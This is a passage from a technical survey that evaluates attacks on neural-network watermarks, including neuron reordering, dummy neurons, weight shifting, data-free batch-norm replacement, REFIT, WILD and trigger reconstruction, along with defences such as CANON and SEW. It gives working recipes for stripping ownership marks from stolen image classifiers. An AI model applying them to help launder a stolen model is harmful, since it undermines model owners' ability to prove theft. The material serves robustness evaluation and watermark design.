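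### Rearranging a network without changing its outputs

Many different neural networks can compute the same function. For example, anyone can reorder a layer's neurons (the units that each compute one intermediate value) and adjust the next layer to match, as with Uchida's filters. Fine-tuning and pruning can lower a model's accuracy, but this reordering doesn't change accuracy and needs no data or training.

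de Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *A hitchhiker’s guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, compared reordering with ordinary changes. They call it a geometric attack, after the media attacks that shift or rotate a picture so that the detector looks for the mark in the wrong places. The table shows their results for VGG16, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

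| Change | Uchida: model error | Uchida: bits correct | DeepSigns: model error | DeepSigns: bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 100% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Strong random noise in the marked layer | 31.4% | 100% | 25.9% | 100% |
| Pruning 99% of the marked layer | 25.2% | 100% | 18.5% | 100% |
| Further training | 11.8% | 100% | 11.9% | 100% |
| Quantising the marked layer to 2 bits | 90% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
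| Reordering neurons | 11.9% | 49% | 11.2% | 62.5% |

Both marks survived every change that left the model usable, except reordering. The 62.5% for DeepSigns is probably a chance match rather than partial survival. All its readings in the study are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a 16-bit message, and an unmarked model would match ten or more of 16 bits about 23% of the time.

Different reorderings defeat the two schemes. DeepSigns reads the values that a layer produces, so reordering the neurons of that layer puts the values in the wrong places. That change doesn't affect Uchida's scheme, which averages over the layer's filters, but reordering the previous layer rearranges the entries of the average.

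Lukas and colleagues also tested random reordering and found that it removed only DeepSigns. They had designed the attack for that scheme, and probably did not reorder the layer before the one carrying Uchida's mark in a way that changed the mark's reading. The mathematics supports de Sousa Trias and colleagues, since swapping entries of $w$ changes its projections onto fixed random rows.

An attacker can also rescale the weights. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. An attacker can multiply all the weights leading into a ReLU neuron by 10 and divide those leading out by 10 without changing the network's outputs. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, used reordering and rescaling to attack white-box marks.

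A year later the same team added neurons to the network. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, call them dummy neurons, because they leave every output as it was. The attacker can make them in three ways:

- **Zero neurons** have only zeros for their incoming or outgoing weights, so they contribute nothing. They are easy to find.
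- **Cliques** are groups of neurons with identical incoming weights, whose outgoing weights add up to zero. Each one sends something to the next layer, but together they cancel out.
- **Splits** replace one neuron with several copies, whose outgoing weights add up to those of the original.

The attacker then rescales the neurons and shuffles them among the originals to make them harder to find.

A two-neuron network is enough to show the effect. Let the input be a single number $x$. The first neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the second $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output is three times the first plus the second. An input of 2 gives 6, and an input of $-2$ gives 2. The owner reads a two-bit message by projecting the outgoing weights $(3, 1)$ onto the secret rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The projections are 2 and $-1$, so the message is 10.

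| Change | Outgoing weights | Projections | Message read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2 and −1 | 10 |
| Swap the two neurons | (1, 3) | −2 and 5 | 01 |
| Divide the second neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10 | (3, 10) | −7 and 17 | 01 |
| Split the first neuron into two copies with outgoing weights −2 and 5 | (−2, 5, 1), cut to (−2, 5) | −7 and 12 | 01 |

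All four networks give the same output for every input, but the mark reads as 01 in the last three, so both bits are wrong. The last row of the table has three weights, but each secret row has only two numbers, so the owner has to discard a weight. The reading shown is for an owner who drops the neuron with the smallest weights, which here is an original one.

Adding dummy neurons stopped the reading program from working in most of the nine schemes that Yan and colleagues attacked, because the layer no longer had the expected size. This is a software fault, and the mark would not be lost if the owner could still recover the message by other means. The researchers therefore repaired the programs so that they dropped the neurons with the smallest weights until the size was right. Even with this repair, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons raised the share of wrong bits above the removal threshold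 in most cases.

The attack did not change the performance of any of the nine models. A marked network for CIFAR-10 stayed at 91.55% accuracy while Uchida's mark became unreadable. RIGA's mark also failed, although it had survived repeated overwriting. In a scheme that hides a short text in a classifier, "this is my signature" was read back as unrelated symbols after the attacker added 50% more neurons. A scheme that stores a QR code in the pattern of a network's pruned connections was a partial exception. According to the paper, this mark survived once the researchers had repaired the size mismatch.

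### Putting the network back in order

An owner who still has the original model can reverse many of these changes. To undo a reordering, de Sousa Trias and colleagues compared every neuron in the suspect model with every neuron in the original and moved each one to the position of its closest match. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This restored the readings, even when they combined the reordering with noise, pruning, further training or quantisation. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number does not change cosine similarity, so the comparison can also find a rescaled neuron, though the owner must still correct its scale.

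Dummy neurons are harder to undo. Yan and colleagues considered three defenders:

- A defender who knows only that dummy neurons exist can search for unusual weights. This finds zero neurons fairly well, but splits much less often, because their weights resemble those of the neurons they came from.
- A defender who knows the attack but lacks the original model can work through the network from the first layer, merge neurons whose incoming weights are proportional, and delete any whose combined outgoing weights are zero. This removed the dummy neurons, but all nine marks stayed unreadable because the defender did not know how the attacker had rescaled the remaining neurons.
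- A defender who also has the original model can compare the two and restore the order and scale, and with them the mark.

The attack is therefore less final than the unchanged accuracy suggests, since an owner who sues over a stolen model will normally have kept a copy. However, Uchida's scheme lets an expert check a message with only the suspect file and the key. If the expert must first align the file with the owner's model, the other side can ask where that model came from and whether the alignment was fair. The owner should fix the alignment procedure in advance and also run it on unmarked models to show that it does not create false matches.

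*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) argues that an owner can undo the restructuring without the original model. The paper's method, CANON, uses a constraint that every attack of this kind must satisfy. For a clique of dummy neurons to have no effect, its contributions must cancel in every later layer that receives them. In modern image networks, one layer often feeds several others, so the same relations must hold in many places.

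CANON runs a small set of inputs through the suspect network and records how strongly each neuron responds. Neurons that never respond, or that always respond in proportion to one another, are probably dummies or copies. The program merges them and adjusts every later layer that uses their outputs, including layers where branches of the network join. The resulting network is compact and computes the same function. Jiang and colleagues report that the method succeeded in every case without reducing accuracy, even when an attacker mixed all three kinds of dummy neuron across layers and branches.

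Removing the extra neurons does not by itself undo changes to the scale and order of the original ones. Part of the paper's evidence for recovery is a check that the repaired weights match the original model's, ignoring the order of the neurons and, optionally, their scale. In the two-neuron example, changing either the order or the scale is enough to make both bits wrong, so a repaired model can pass this check and still need the original to make the message readable. The paper reports that the owners' reading programs worked again, and it notes that an owner usually has the original. Its claim of full recovery is most convincing when the owner does. Recovery from the suspect file alone needs a separate test, in which the attacker also shuffles and rescales the original neurons and the defender has no reference model.

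CANON also needs a network whose sequence of operations it can trace in advance, and it adjusts only convolutional and fully connected layers. It does not carry its changes through attention layers or layer normalisation, both of which are common in language models. An evaluator could also test whether CANON still works if the attacker fine-tunes the network briefly after adding the dummy neurons. The copies would then no longer be exactly proportional, and CANON would need a looser tolerance to recognise them, which increases the risk of merging neurons that differ.

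The attack and its repair both take little compute compared with training, so an evaluator can include them in any test of a weight watermark. The useful results are the share of correct bits before and after realignment, and what the owner needed for the realignment.

### Shifting the filters against their average

Averaging the filters protects Uchida's mark from one kind of reordering, but it also gives an attacker a target. An attacker who does not know the secret table can still calculate the average $w$ that the owner will multiply by it.

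Lukas and colleagues exploited this with weight shifting, a gentler version of inverting every filter. If $F_1, \dots, F_L$ are a layer's filters and $\bar{F}$ is their average, the attacker replaces each filter with

$$F_i' = F_i - s\,\bar{F} - t A,$$

where $A$ is random noise in the shape of a filter, and $s$ and $t$ control the size of the two changes. The attacker does this in every convolutional layer and then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy.

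Averaging both sides shows what happens to the mark:

$$\bar{F}' = (1 - s)\,\bar{F} - t A.$$

With $s = 1$ the original average disappears, and only noise determines the bits. A smaller $s$ also helps the attacker. In the toy example from the first section, the projections that encoded the bits 10 were 0.57 and $-0.31$. With $s = 0.9$ they shrink to about 0.06 and $-0.03$. The signs are still right, but a little noise or fine-tuning is now enough to flip them. This attack damages the model less than reversing whole filters would, because every filter loses the same component and the differences between filters remain.

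Weight shifting was the only attack in the study that removed Uchida's mark by editing the model, and it did so on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other editing attacks included fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and overwriting. An evaluation limited to those attacks would have found the scheme robust to editing. Other researchers did remove the same mark by overwriting, so the result depends on each attack's settings as well as on which attacks are tested. The wide range of strengths in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* shows how much one such setting can matter.

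The attack requires no secret information, only the published fact that the owner averages the filters. It also worked on DeepMarks, which reads its message in a similar way. NeuralMark selects individual weights from the flattened layer before averaging, so subtracting the average filter should affect it less. But an evaluator should test this, because fine-tuning after the shift also changes the selected weights.

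### Replacing normalisation layers without any data

Some designers put the mark in batch normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each channel of intermediate values, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$:

$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a - \hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}} + \beta$$

The model file stores the layer's estimates $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ from training. The schemes that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González attacked in October 2026 hide their bits in the scales. FedIPR embeds marks shared by everyone who helped train the model, and FedTracker gives each participant's copy a different mark so the owner can trace a leak.

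Designers liked these layers because they have few numbers to mark, marking them has little effect on accuracy, and fine-tuning hardly disturbs them. The same properties help the attacker, because the marked numbers are a small, separate part of the network, and the stored estimates show what kind of input each layer normally receives. The attack uses these properties in two steps.

First, the attacker erases the mark. For each layer, the attacker generates random values with the stored means and standard deviations, passes these values through the layer, and calculates one mean and one standard deviation for the whole output. They set every offset to that mean and every scale to that standard deviation. This makes all the scales in a layer equal, so their signs and differences no longer carry a message.

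Keeping more of the original, for instance by only making the negative scales positive, is not necessarily better. In FedIPR the network learned its task and the mark together, so traces of the mark had spread to other layers. Matching the original statistics channel by channel brought part of the message back, with bit accuracy well above chance.

Second, the attacker repairs the model. They start with images of random noise, assign each a random class, and adjust the pixels until the stolen model classifies the image correctly and the inputs to its normalisation layers have roughly the same statistics as in training. This produces 1,600 crude substitute photographs, which the attacker uses to train only the scales and offsets. The images are good enough to adjust so few numbers, though too poor to train a new model.

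Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González compared the attack with the two simpler ones described earlier, full fine-tuning and fast retraining of the normalisation layers. Both ran for 50 epochs on a participant's own data. For FedIPR, the retraining used 10 times the original learning rate instead of 100 times. They averaged the results over attempts by five participants.

| Scheme, model and dataset | Measure | Before | Full fine-tuning | Retraining normalisation layers | Data-free attack |
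|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedIPR, AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy | 89.94% | 75.08% | 83.80% | 88.17% |
| | Bits correct | 95.69% | 66.04% | 65.74% | 52.37% |
| FedIPR, ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Model accuracy | 71.74% | 45.65% | 61.25% | 70.03% |
| | Bits correct | 94.25% | 58.30% | 64.40% | 50.40% |
| FedTracker, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy | 89.59% | 79.68% | 86.48% | 87.62% |
| | Bits correct | 96.56% | 95.31% | 76.41% | 49.22% |
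| FedTracker, ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | Model accuracy | 73.67% | 73.61% | 66.88% | 72.46% |
| | Bits correct | 97.03% | 94.53% | 70.31% | 50.47% |

For FedTracker on VGG16, full fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy by almost ten points and left 95.31% of the watermark bits correct. The data-free attack lowered accuracy by two points and left 49.22% of the bits correct, which is no better than guessing. An evaluator who tested only fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that a thief has to ruin the model to remove the mark.

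Fine-tuning did not reveal the weakness because it barely changed the scales that held the message. It adjusted the whole network to one participant's small dataset, which reduced accuracy on other photographs. That loss made the test look severe, although most of it had nothing to do with the mark.

The data-free attack lowered FedIPR's bit accuracy to 50.40% while reducing the model's accuracy by less than two points. The fine-tuning results are therefore also misleading about whether the mark can be removed without damaging the model. Under full fine-tuning, bit accuracy fell to 58.30% and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 26 points, which suggests that it cannot.

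Using real photographs instead of the substitutes left slightly more watermark bits readable in all four cases. It improved the model's accuracy in three of them, but by less than two points.

The experiments cover two schemes and three kinds of image classifier. Several other schemes borrow FedIPR's embedding method directly, so the attack probably threatens them too. The researchers could not test two schemes similar to FedTracker because their code was not public and their designers did not answer requests for it. Models with custom normalisation layers may be harder to attack without data if those layers do not store comparable statistics.

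Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González advise designers not to put marks in parts of a network that someone can isolate and replace. They suggest either embedding the message in weights that matter to the task, and accepting some loss of accuracy, or hiding which weights carry it. GreedyMark already follows the first suggestion, but other attacks have still worked against it. Strong overwriting reduced its bit accuracy to 49.6% in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, and Yan and colleagues used dummy neurons to make its message unreadable without reducing the network's accuracy. Embedding a mark in important weights makes them harder to replace, but the owner still needs a way to read the message after an attacker rearranges them.

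## Attacks on marks stored in secret input-output pairs

Reordering, rescaling or adding neurons cannot remove a trigger-set watermark, because these changes keep the model's outputs the same for every input, including the secret ones. An attacker with the model's file has to stop the model from producing the secret labels while keeping it able to do its real task.

### Why a network can forget one without the other

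*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* starts from the idea that the owner trains the model on two kinds of input. Ordinary photographs follow general rules, and the model learns to classify them correctly. The secret inputs break those rules, so the model has to learn them as exceptions. An attacker who trains the model further, using only ordinary photographs, reinforces the rules but not the exceptions.

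For example, suppose a toy model with two weights gives each photograph the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and labels it "airplane" if the score is positive and "car" if it is negative. Here $x_1$ describes the object's shape and is 1 for airplanes and $-1$ for cars, while $x_2$ is 1 if the photograph has the owner's secret stamp and 0 if it doesn't. The marked model has $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, so a stamped car scores $-2 + 3 = 1$ and the model labels it "airplane", as the owner intended.

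1. The attacker halves both weights, to 1 and 1.5. An ordinary car now scores $-1$ and a stamped car 0.5. The labels are the same as before, but the model is less sure of them.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the model on ordinary photographs. Because $x_2$ is 0 in all of them, the training has no effect on $w_2$. It raises $w_1$ back to 2, and a stamped car now scores $-2 + 1.5 = -0.5$. The model labels it "car", and the mark is gone.

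Without the first step, fine-tuning would change little, because the original model was already confident about ordinary photographs. In a real network, the weights that store the watermark also help classify ordinary photographs to some extent, so the attacker has to give up some accuracy or supply more data.

### Regularising, then fine-tuning

The paper's white-box attack has two steps and requires no knowledge of the secret inputs. The attacker first trains the model with strong L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so pulls every weight towards zero. The penalty covers all layers because the attacker does not know which ones hold the mark. This step removes the mark but also lowers accuracy, so the attacker then fine-tunes the model on a larger set of pictures, using the marked model's answers as labels.

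The paper tested the attack on stamped photographs, noise and abstract images. It reports full removal for all three, with recall falling to about the level of guessing.

| Task and secret inputs | Time to train the marked model | Time to remove the mark |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stamped photographs | 166 minutes | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 178 minutes | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 112 minutes | 33 minutes |
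| CIFAR-100, abstract images | 203 minutes | 10 minutes |

At these times, the surrogate models had lost between 2.4 and 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Longer fine-tuning could recover more of that accuracy.

The attack needs no labels, but it needs many pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had 25,000, half of the training set, and the owner trained on the other half. On CIFAR-100, splitting the data this way would have lowered accuracy by 10%, so the attacker used the same pictures as the owner. The CIFAR-100 result therefore assumes that the attacker has the owner's training pictures.

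The experiments also stopped training based on recall on the secret inputs, which a thief could not measure. The paper suggests that a thief could instead use the paper's own classifier for telling marked models from unmarked ones. For abstract images on CIFAR tasks, however, that classifier averaged only 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A fairer test would choose the regularisation strength in advance by practising on other marked models.

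The paper also warns against using this attack to remove a malicious backdoor from a model, because even a tiny remnant of the backdoor might be dangerous, whereas a thief could tolerate a tiny remnant of a watermark.

### REFIT

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) found in *REFIT* that fine-tuning alone could remove trigger-set marks if the learning rate was high enough. Adi and colleagues had fine-tuned at a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of their initial training rate. Chen and colleagues repeated that experiment but doubled the rate every 20 epochs. The model barely changed at around 0.001, began to change noticeably at 0.005, and lost the mark only at higher rates.

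The REFIT attack starts fine-tuning at a high learning rate, such as 0.05, and lowers it gradually. The attacker can choose the starting rate without the owner's key. It should be high enough that accuracy drops sharply in the first few steps, but low enough that accuracy recovers as the rate falls. The sharp drop suggests that the weights have moved far enough to disturb the mark.

With little data, accuracy does not recover fully, because the model forgets part of its real task along with the mark. REFIT has two ways of limiting this loss. One is elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changes to weights that matter for the task:

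$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log f_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for picture $x$. $F_i$ measures how strongly that probability responds to weight $i$. The attacker estimates $F_i$ from their own photographs, none of which is a secret input. In the toy model, $x_2$ is 0 in all of those photographs, so $F_2$ is zero and the penalty discourages changes to $w_1$ but not to $w_2$.

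The other safeguard is to add unlabelled pictures and label them with the marked model. These pictures can come from a different source and show different things. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 pictures from STL-10 or a reduced version of ImageNet, and kept only the marked model's top label for each one because training on its full outputs tended to leave recall higher.

They attacked four kinds of mark: stamped photographs, abstract images, Frontier Stitching and exponential weighting. Exponential weighting gives wrong labels to some ordinary photographs and trains the model to rely more heavily on its largest weights. The table shows model accuracy for two of the four when the attacker has 20% of the labelled training set, or 10,000 pictures. The last column is for an attacker with only unlabelled pictures. Where they tried two sources of unlabelled pictures, the table gives the better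 result.

| Task and secret inputs | Marked model | New model trained on the 20% | High rate only | With the penalty | With unlabelled pictures | Unlabelled pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, stamped | 93.23% | 87.40% | 92.12% | 92.90% | 92.80% | 92.53% |
| CIFAR-10, abstract | 93.63% | 87.40% | 91.19% | 91.85% | 92.41% | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-100, stamped | 73.83% | 56.72% | 68.88% | 71.80% | 72.06% | 70.75% |
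| CIFAR-100, abstract | 73.37% | 56.72% | 68.55% | 69.91% | 71.02% | 66.79% |

After every REFIT attack, recall of these marks was at or below the decision threshold, which was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds so that none of ten unmarked models exceeded them. With 100 random labels and ten classes, an unmarked model would match 20 or more labels only about 0.2% of the time, so recall just below 20% could still be suspicious.

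The second column shows why this attacker benefits from stealing a model. On CIFAR-100, a model trained from scratch on the same labelled pictures is at least 14 points less accurate than a stolen one after removal with unlabelled pictures. The paper also suggests that unlabelled pictures alone can bring accuracy within 1% of the marked model on both tasks. Its results support this for stamped photographs and exponential weighting on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the smallest loss was 1.5 points, and the loss for abstract images was 6.6 points, above the usual five-point limit.

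The attack also harmed some classes more than others. In one CIFAR-100 model, the five worst classes had accuracies of 34% to 43% after fine-tuning at the high learning rate alone. Adding unlabelled pictures raised the range to 46%–56%.

Removal is even easier for an attacker who wants the model for a new task. Chen and colleagues moved marked models from the reduced ImageNet to STL-10 and removed all four kinds of mark. With both safeguards, the resulting models were slightly more accurate than models fine-tuned for STL-10 without any attempt at removal. Because STL-10 has different labels, the researchers had to restore each model's original output layer to check for the mark. Evaluators should do the same, or they could mistake a missing output layer for a removed mark.

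### Imitating a trigger with random patches

Some attackers guess that the secret inputs are ordinary photographs with something added. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, reasoned that a stamp covers part of the picture and makes the network respond more strongly to the stamp than to the object. Their attack, WILD, trains the network to ignore such obstructions without trying to find the actual stamp.

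The attacker makes ten copies of each photograph and covers a random rectangle in each with noise. The training loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{covered}} + \beta\, D\big(G(x),\, G(\tilde{x})\big)$$

$L_{\text{covered}}$ is the ordinary loss on the covered photographs with their correct labels. $G$ gives the activations after the last convolutional layer, and $D$ measures the difference between these activations for a clean photograph $x$ and for its covered copy $\tilde{x}$. Liu and colleagues found the second part necessary because covered photographs alone did not remove the marks.

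They tried three versions of $D$. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for one of them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each cell shows model accuracy, then recall.

| Secret inputs | Marked model | 10% of training data | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square in one corner | 91.31%, 99.38% | 88.71%, 47.94% | 89.81%, 8.04% | 90.87%, 9.23% |
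| Noise | 90.64%, 100% | 89.58%, 0.37% | 90.46%, 1.39% | 90.62%, 0.56% |
| Unrelated images | 91.69%, 100% | 87.32%, 18% | 88.93%, 16% | 89.67%, 12% |

With 10,000 photographs or more, the attack removed all three marks and lowered accuracy by less than three points. With 5,000, it left almost half the recall for the corner square. Another version of $D$, based on cross-entropy, left recall at 97.42%. The third version reduced recall to 2.78%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 5.15 points, just over the usual limit. Unrelated images were harder to remove than the noise pattern, probably because covering part of an ordinary photograph does not make it resemble a picture from a different source.

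Liu and colleagues report that WILD outperforms REFIT, but they replaced REFIT's original optimiser with RMSProp and tried only three learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.005. For the corner square, at a rate of 0.001, their version of REFIT left 1.71% recall when the attacker had 10% of the data and 96.36% when the attacker had 20%. More data should not make an attack fail so badly, so this may reflect chance differences between runs or a mistake. Repeating each attack several times would show which.

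### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence against malicious backdoors, tries to recover the stamp itself. It looks for the smallest change that makes the model give the same label to any photograph. The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

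The loss $\ell$ is low when the model gives the changed photograph $x'$ the label $y_t$, and the term $\lambda|m|$ keeps the changed area small. The program repeats the search for each label. Getting the model to label any photograph "ship" normally takes a large change. If the owner has trained the model to label stamped photographs "airplane", a small patch is enough for that label, and the unusually small mask reveals the mark.

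The attacker doesn't need to recover the exact stamp, because a network also responds to patterns that resemble the one it learned. *SEW* calls these approximate keys, and shows reconstructed patterns that look little like the original word "TEST" but still produce the owner's label. The attacker can add such a pattern to ordinary photographs, label them correctly, and train the model on them. This teaches the model to ignore the pattern, and often the real stamp too.

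Aiken, Kim and Woo (2020), in *Neural Network Laundering*, turned this defence into a removal attack with three steps:

1. Reconstruct a likely trigger with Neural Cleanse.
2. Compare each neuron's average activation on photographs with and without the reconstructed trigger. Where the trigger raises the activation by more than a set amount, set the neuron's incoming weights to zero. In a convolutional layer, reset the whole channel.
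3. Retrain the model on photographs that carry the reconstructed trigger but have correct labels.

The attacker then repeats the process on the retrained model. Resetting removes the neurons that respond most to the trigger, and retraining restores performance on the real task.

Aiken and colleagues report that the attack removed most of the marks they tested, including those that used stamped, noise and unrelated images. In some experiments, the attacker's data was less than 1% of the size of the original training set. WILD and REFIT used far more data, though REFIT can work without labels.

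The accuracy results are less impressive, with surrogate models staying above 97% on MNIST but only above 80% on CIFAR-10. Adi's marked CIFAR-10 models had accuracies of almost 94%, so a model close to 80% would have lost far more than five points. Aiken and colleagues argue that a thief may accept some loss to save the time and money needed to collect data and design a network. That may be true of a thief with very few photographs, but an evaluator should compare the surrogate's accuracy with that of a model the same thief could train from scratch.

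Reconstruction works best when all the secret inputs share one small pattern. Abstract images with random labels have no such pattern. Aiken and colleagues extended the method to unrelated images by also using the reconstructed masks during retraining.

### Imitating the secret inputs

The adaptive attacker of Lee and colleagues, who knows how the owner made the secret inputs, trains an autoencoder, a network that takes in a picture and produces a new version of it, to make imitations. Its loss combines two aims:

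$$L(x, y_t) = L_{\text{ae}}(x, x') + \lambda\, L_f\big(y_t, f(x')\big)$$

$L_{\text{ae}}$ keeps the new picture $x'$ close to what the owner's method would produce from $x$. $L_f$ pushes $x'$ toward pictures that the stolen model labels $y_t$. To attack Adi's scheme, for example, the attacker collects abstract images from the internet and alters them slightly until the model gives them the chosen label.

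The attacker does not know which labels the owner used, so they train one autoencoder for each class. This takes 3 to 12 minutes per class, or 5 to 20 hours for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The attacker then gives every imitation a random label other than $y_t$ and adds it to the fine-tuning data. The rest of the attack matches the plain fine-tuning test.

| Secret inputs and task | Recall after plain fine-tuning | Recall after fine-tuning with imitations |
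|---|---|---|
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 99.14% | 3.78% |
| Noise, GTSRB | 84.46% | 5.63% |
| Unrelated images, CIFAR-10 | 99.10% | 17.26% |
| Unrelated images, TinyImageNet | 99.40% | 15.80% |
| Unrelated images, GTSRB | 100% | 99.77% |
| Stamped photographs, GTSRB | 0.36% | 53.96% |
| Abstract images, GTSRB | 51% | 83% |

In the first four rows, a mark that had looked robust became weak or unreadable while the models stayed within the accuracy limit. Plain fine-tuning reveals little of this weakness because its training data includes nothing that resembles the secret inputs.

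On GTSRB, the traffic-sign task, the attack at first failed against unrelated images. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to the CIFAR-100 pictures they had added to preserve accuracy. Without these pictures, recall fell to 0% and the model lost no accuracy. The marked model had labelled the added pictures, which were also unrelated to traffic signs, so they may have reinforced the behaviour that the imitations were meant to erase.

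For stamped photographs on GTSRB, the imitations made the attack much less effective. Lee and colleagues found that their autoencoders imitated noise well but printed content poorly. This explains why the extra step did not help, but explains less well why it hurt. Training the model on irrelevant pictures with random labels may have slowed its forgetting of the real stamp.

An attack that uses more knowledge is therefore not always stronger. But an attacker who knows the method can also leave out the imitations, so an evaluator should run both versions and keep the lower recall. At a threshold of 80%, plain fine-tuning removed the mark from 36 of the 55 models, the adaptive version removed it from 39, and at least one of the two removed it from 42.

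Lee and colleagues used the same imitations for pruning. The adaptive attacker compares the network's activations on each photograph and its imitation, and prunes where they differ most instead of removing the smallest weights. For unrelated images on MNIST, recall fell to 17.22%, compared with 99.38% after ordinary pruning. In most other cases, the mark survived or the model lost too much accuracy. On GTSRB, recall for unrelated images fell to 0.81%, but the model lost more than five points of accuracy. The attack damaged only five models that had withstood ordinary pruning, so it adds less to an evaluation than adaptive fine-tuning does.

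### Tying the mark to the main task

If attackers can remove a mark because it is separate from the task, an obvious defence is to make the mark and the task depend on each other. In the toy model, $x_2$ would also help to recognise ordinary airplanes, so fine-tuning on ordinary photographs would restore $w_2$ along with $w_1$, and the mark would return.

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues published entangled watermarks in 2021, designing the scheme mainly to survive model extraction. Its training loss encourages the network to represent secret inputs and ordinary photographs in similar ways, so that both rely on the same neurons. Lee and colleagues report that Jia's team tested the scheme against extraction, fine-tuning, pruning, evasion and ownership piracy, and they class all five attacks as non-adaptive.

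In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the entangled mark did well only on MNIST, where recall was still 97.42% after adaptive fine-tuning. On GTSRB, recall fell from 81.25% to 27.34% after plain fine-tuning and to 33.59% after adaptive fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, recall was already too low before the attacks to learn much about removal from the later results.

*SEW* reports a recall of 100% for the same scheme on CIFAR-10 before attack, using a different network, so the scheme's initial strength evidently depends heavily on the network or settings. Starting at 100% gives the defence a better chance, but two of the three attacks in the paper's main comparison still reduced recall to about 21% or less.

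### Narrowing what the mark responds to

SEW, short for Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking, takes a different approach. It tries to stop the model from responding to approximate keys, so that an attacker who reconstructs a trigger finds nothing useful. The owner trains the model on three sets of pictures:

- ordinary photographs with their correct labels;
- photographs with the secret key, a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels, and the owner's chosen label;
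- photographs with a noisy version of the key and their correct labels.

The third set trains the model not to accept near matches to the key. The training program adjusts the amount of noise during training, because too little would make the real key unreliable and too much would let many approximate keys work. *SEW* measures how closely a key must match as the standard deviation of the noise at which the owner's label and another label become equally likely. On CIFAR-10, the third set reduced this value from 0.357 to 0.036.

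The paper uses this to estimate the number of possible keys, which it treats as the volume of a ball around the real key. The patch has 108 colour values, so shrinking the radius about tenfold reduces the volume by a factor of roughly $10^{107}$. This figure overstates the protection, because an attacker does not try patches at random. Neural Cleanse follows the slope of the loss towards a working pattern, and that pattern may lie outside the ball.

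The removal experiments provide better evidence. They covered six attacks: Neural Cleanse, fine-tuning, fine-pruning (pruning followed by fine-tuning), and three listed in the table, Dehydration, MOTH and FeatureRE. Dehydration, from *Neural Dehydration*, reconstructs likely secret inputs and makes the model unlearn them. MOTH retrains the model so that small patterns no longer change its prediction from one class to another. FeatureRE searches for the trigger in the network's intermediate values instead of the input's pixels.

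The table shows CIFAR-10 results from two papers. The two fine-tuning columns come from Lee and colleagues, and the rest come from *SEW*. The papers mostly used different networks, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Scheme | Plain fine-tuning | Adaptive fine-tuning | Dehydration | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images (IBM) | 99% | 17% | 5% | 54% | 7% |
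| Noise (IBM) | 99% | 4% | 4% | 22% | 4% |
| Abstract images (Adi) | 60% | 54% | 15% | 76% | 97% |
| Exponential weighting | 1% | 2% | 89% | 63% | 98% |
| Entangled | 5% (from 16%) | 1% (from 16%) | 5% | 21% | 95% |
| SEW without noisy keys | Not tested | Not tested | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| SEW | Not tested | Not tested | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The exponential weighting and unrelated images watermarking schemes have almost opposite weaknesses. Exponential weighting largely withstands attacks that look for a trigger, because its secret inputs are unaltered photographs, but plain fine-tuning removes it. Unrelated images survive plain fine-tuning but not the Dehydration or FeatureRE attacks. An evaluator who ran only one kind of attack would therefore rank the two schemes wrongly.

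The last two rows are well controlled because the two models differ only in the noisy keys. After the three attacks, SEW's recall was at least 97.67% and the model's accuracy had fallen by at most about two points. Under fine-tuning and fine-pruning, recall declined only at settings that ruined the model.

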